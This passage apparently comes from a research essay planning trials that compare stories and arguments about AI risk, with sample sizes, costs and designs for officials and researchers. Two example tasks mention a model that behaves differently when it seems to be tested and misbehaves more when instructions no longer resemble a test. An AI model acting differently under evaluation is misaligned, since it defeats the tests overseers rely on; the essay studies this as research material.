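$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting 0.2 SD takes about 390 people per group, and detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number. Groups of 390 should be enough to compare a story with a text about canals. They are probably too small to compare it with an argument, since the average advantage of stories in O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis was only 0.13 SD, which would take about 930 people per group.

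Five groups would need 1,950 people in total for the smaller trial and 7,850 for the larger one. If a quarter didn't return after three months, the researchers would have to start with about 520 people per group for the smaller trial or 2,090 for the larger. With so many measures, they should also name the main comparison in advance, and the best choice is the difference in understanding between the story group and the argument group.

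This would be expensive for a student but not for the field. Wilson paid about $126 for three minutes each from 80 people. At that rate, half an hour each from 7,850 people would cost roughly $120,000. AI in Context's video cost about as much to make ($126,000, according to Abramovitch and Austin).

### Officials and researchers

No one can recruit 1,950 senior officials, so researchers have to learn more from each one. Each official could read about two dangers, one in a story and the other in an argument, with the pairing chosen at random. Comparing each official's two scores removes much of the variation between people. To detect an effect of 0.5 SD, a trial with two separate groups would need about 64 officials in each, or 128 in total. If each official read both forms and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 34 would be enough. A trial of that size would still miss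 small effects, and some officials might guess its purpose when they reached the second text.

Researchers could also pool results from many small sessions. The 43 games in the main study of Intelligence Rising probably had between 340 and 520 players. Half the people who signed up could have taken one test before playing and another afterwards, while the rest took both before they played and served as a comparison group. The designers would also have had to allow for players in the same game hearing the same arguments. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between games, 430 players in games of ten would provide about as much information as 226 people tested separately:

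$$\frac{430}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.1} \approx 226$$

A realistic task would be more useful for officials than a long questionnaire. They could write a page of advice about a new case, such as a model that passed its tests but often mentioned being tested. Two assessors who didn't know what each official had read should mark each page separately, judging the reasoning as well as the recommendation. If they often disagreed, that would show the scores were unreliable.

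AI researchers would find the multiple-choice questions too easy. They could instead predict the results of an unpublished experiment, such as how much more often a model misbehaves when its instructions no longer resemble a test. Their predictions could be checked against the results, and always guessing the worst wouldn't help. Many researchers will already have read *AI 2027*, so the trial would also need a story that is new to them.
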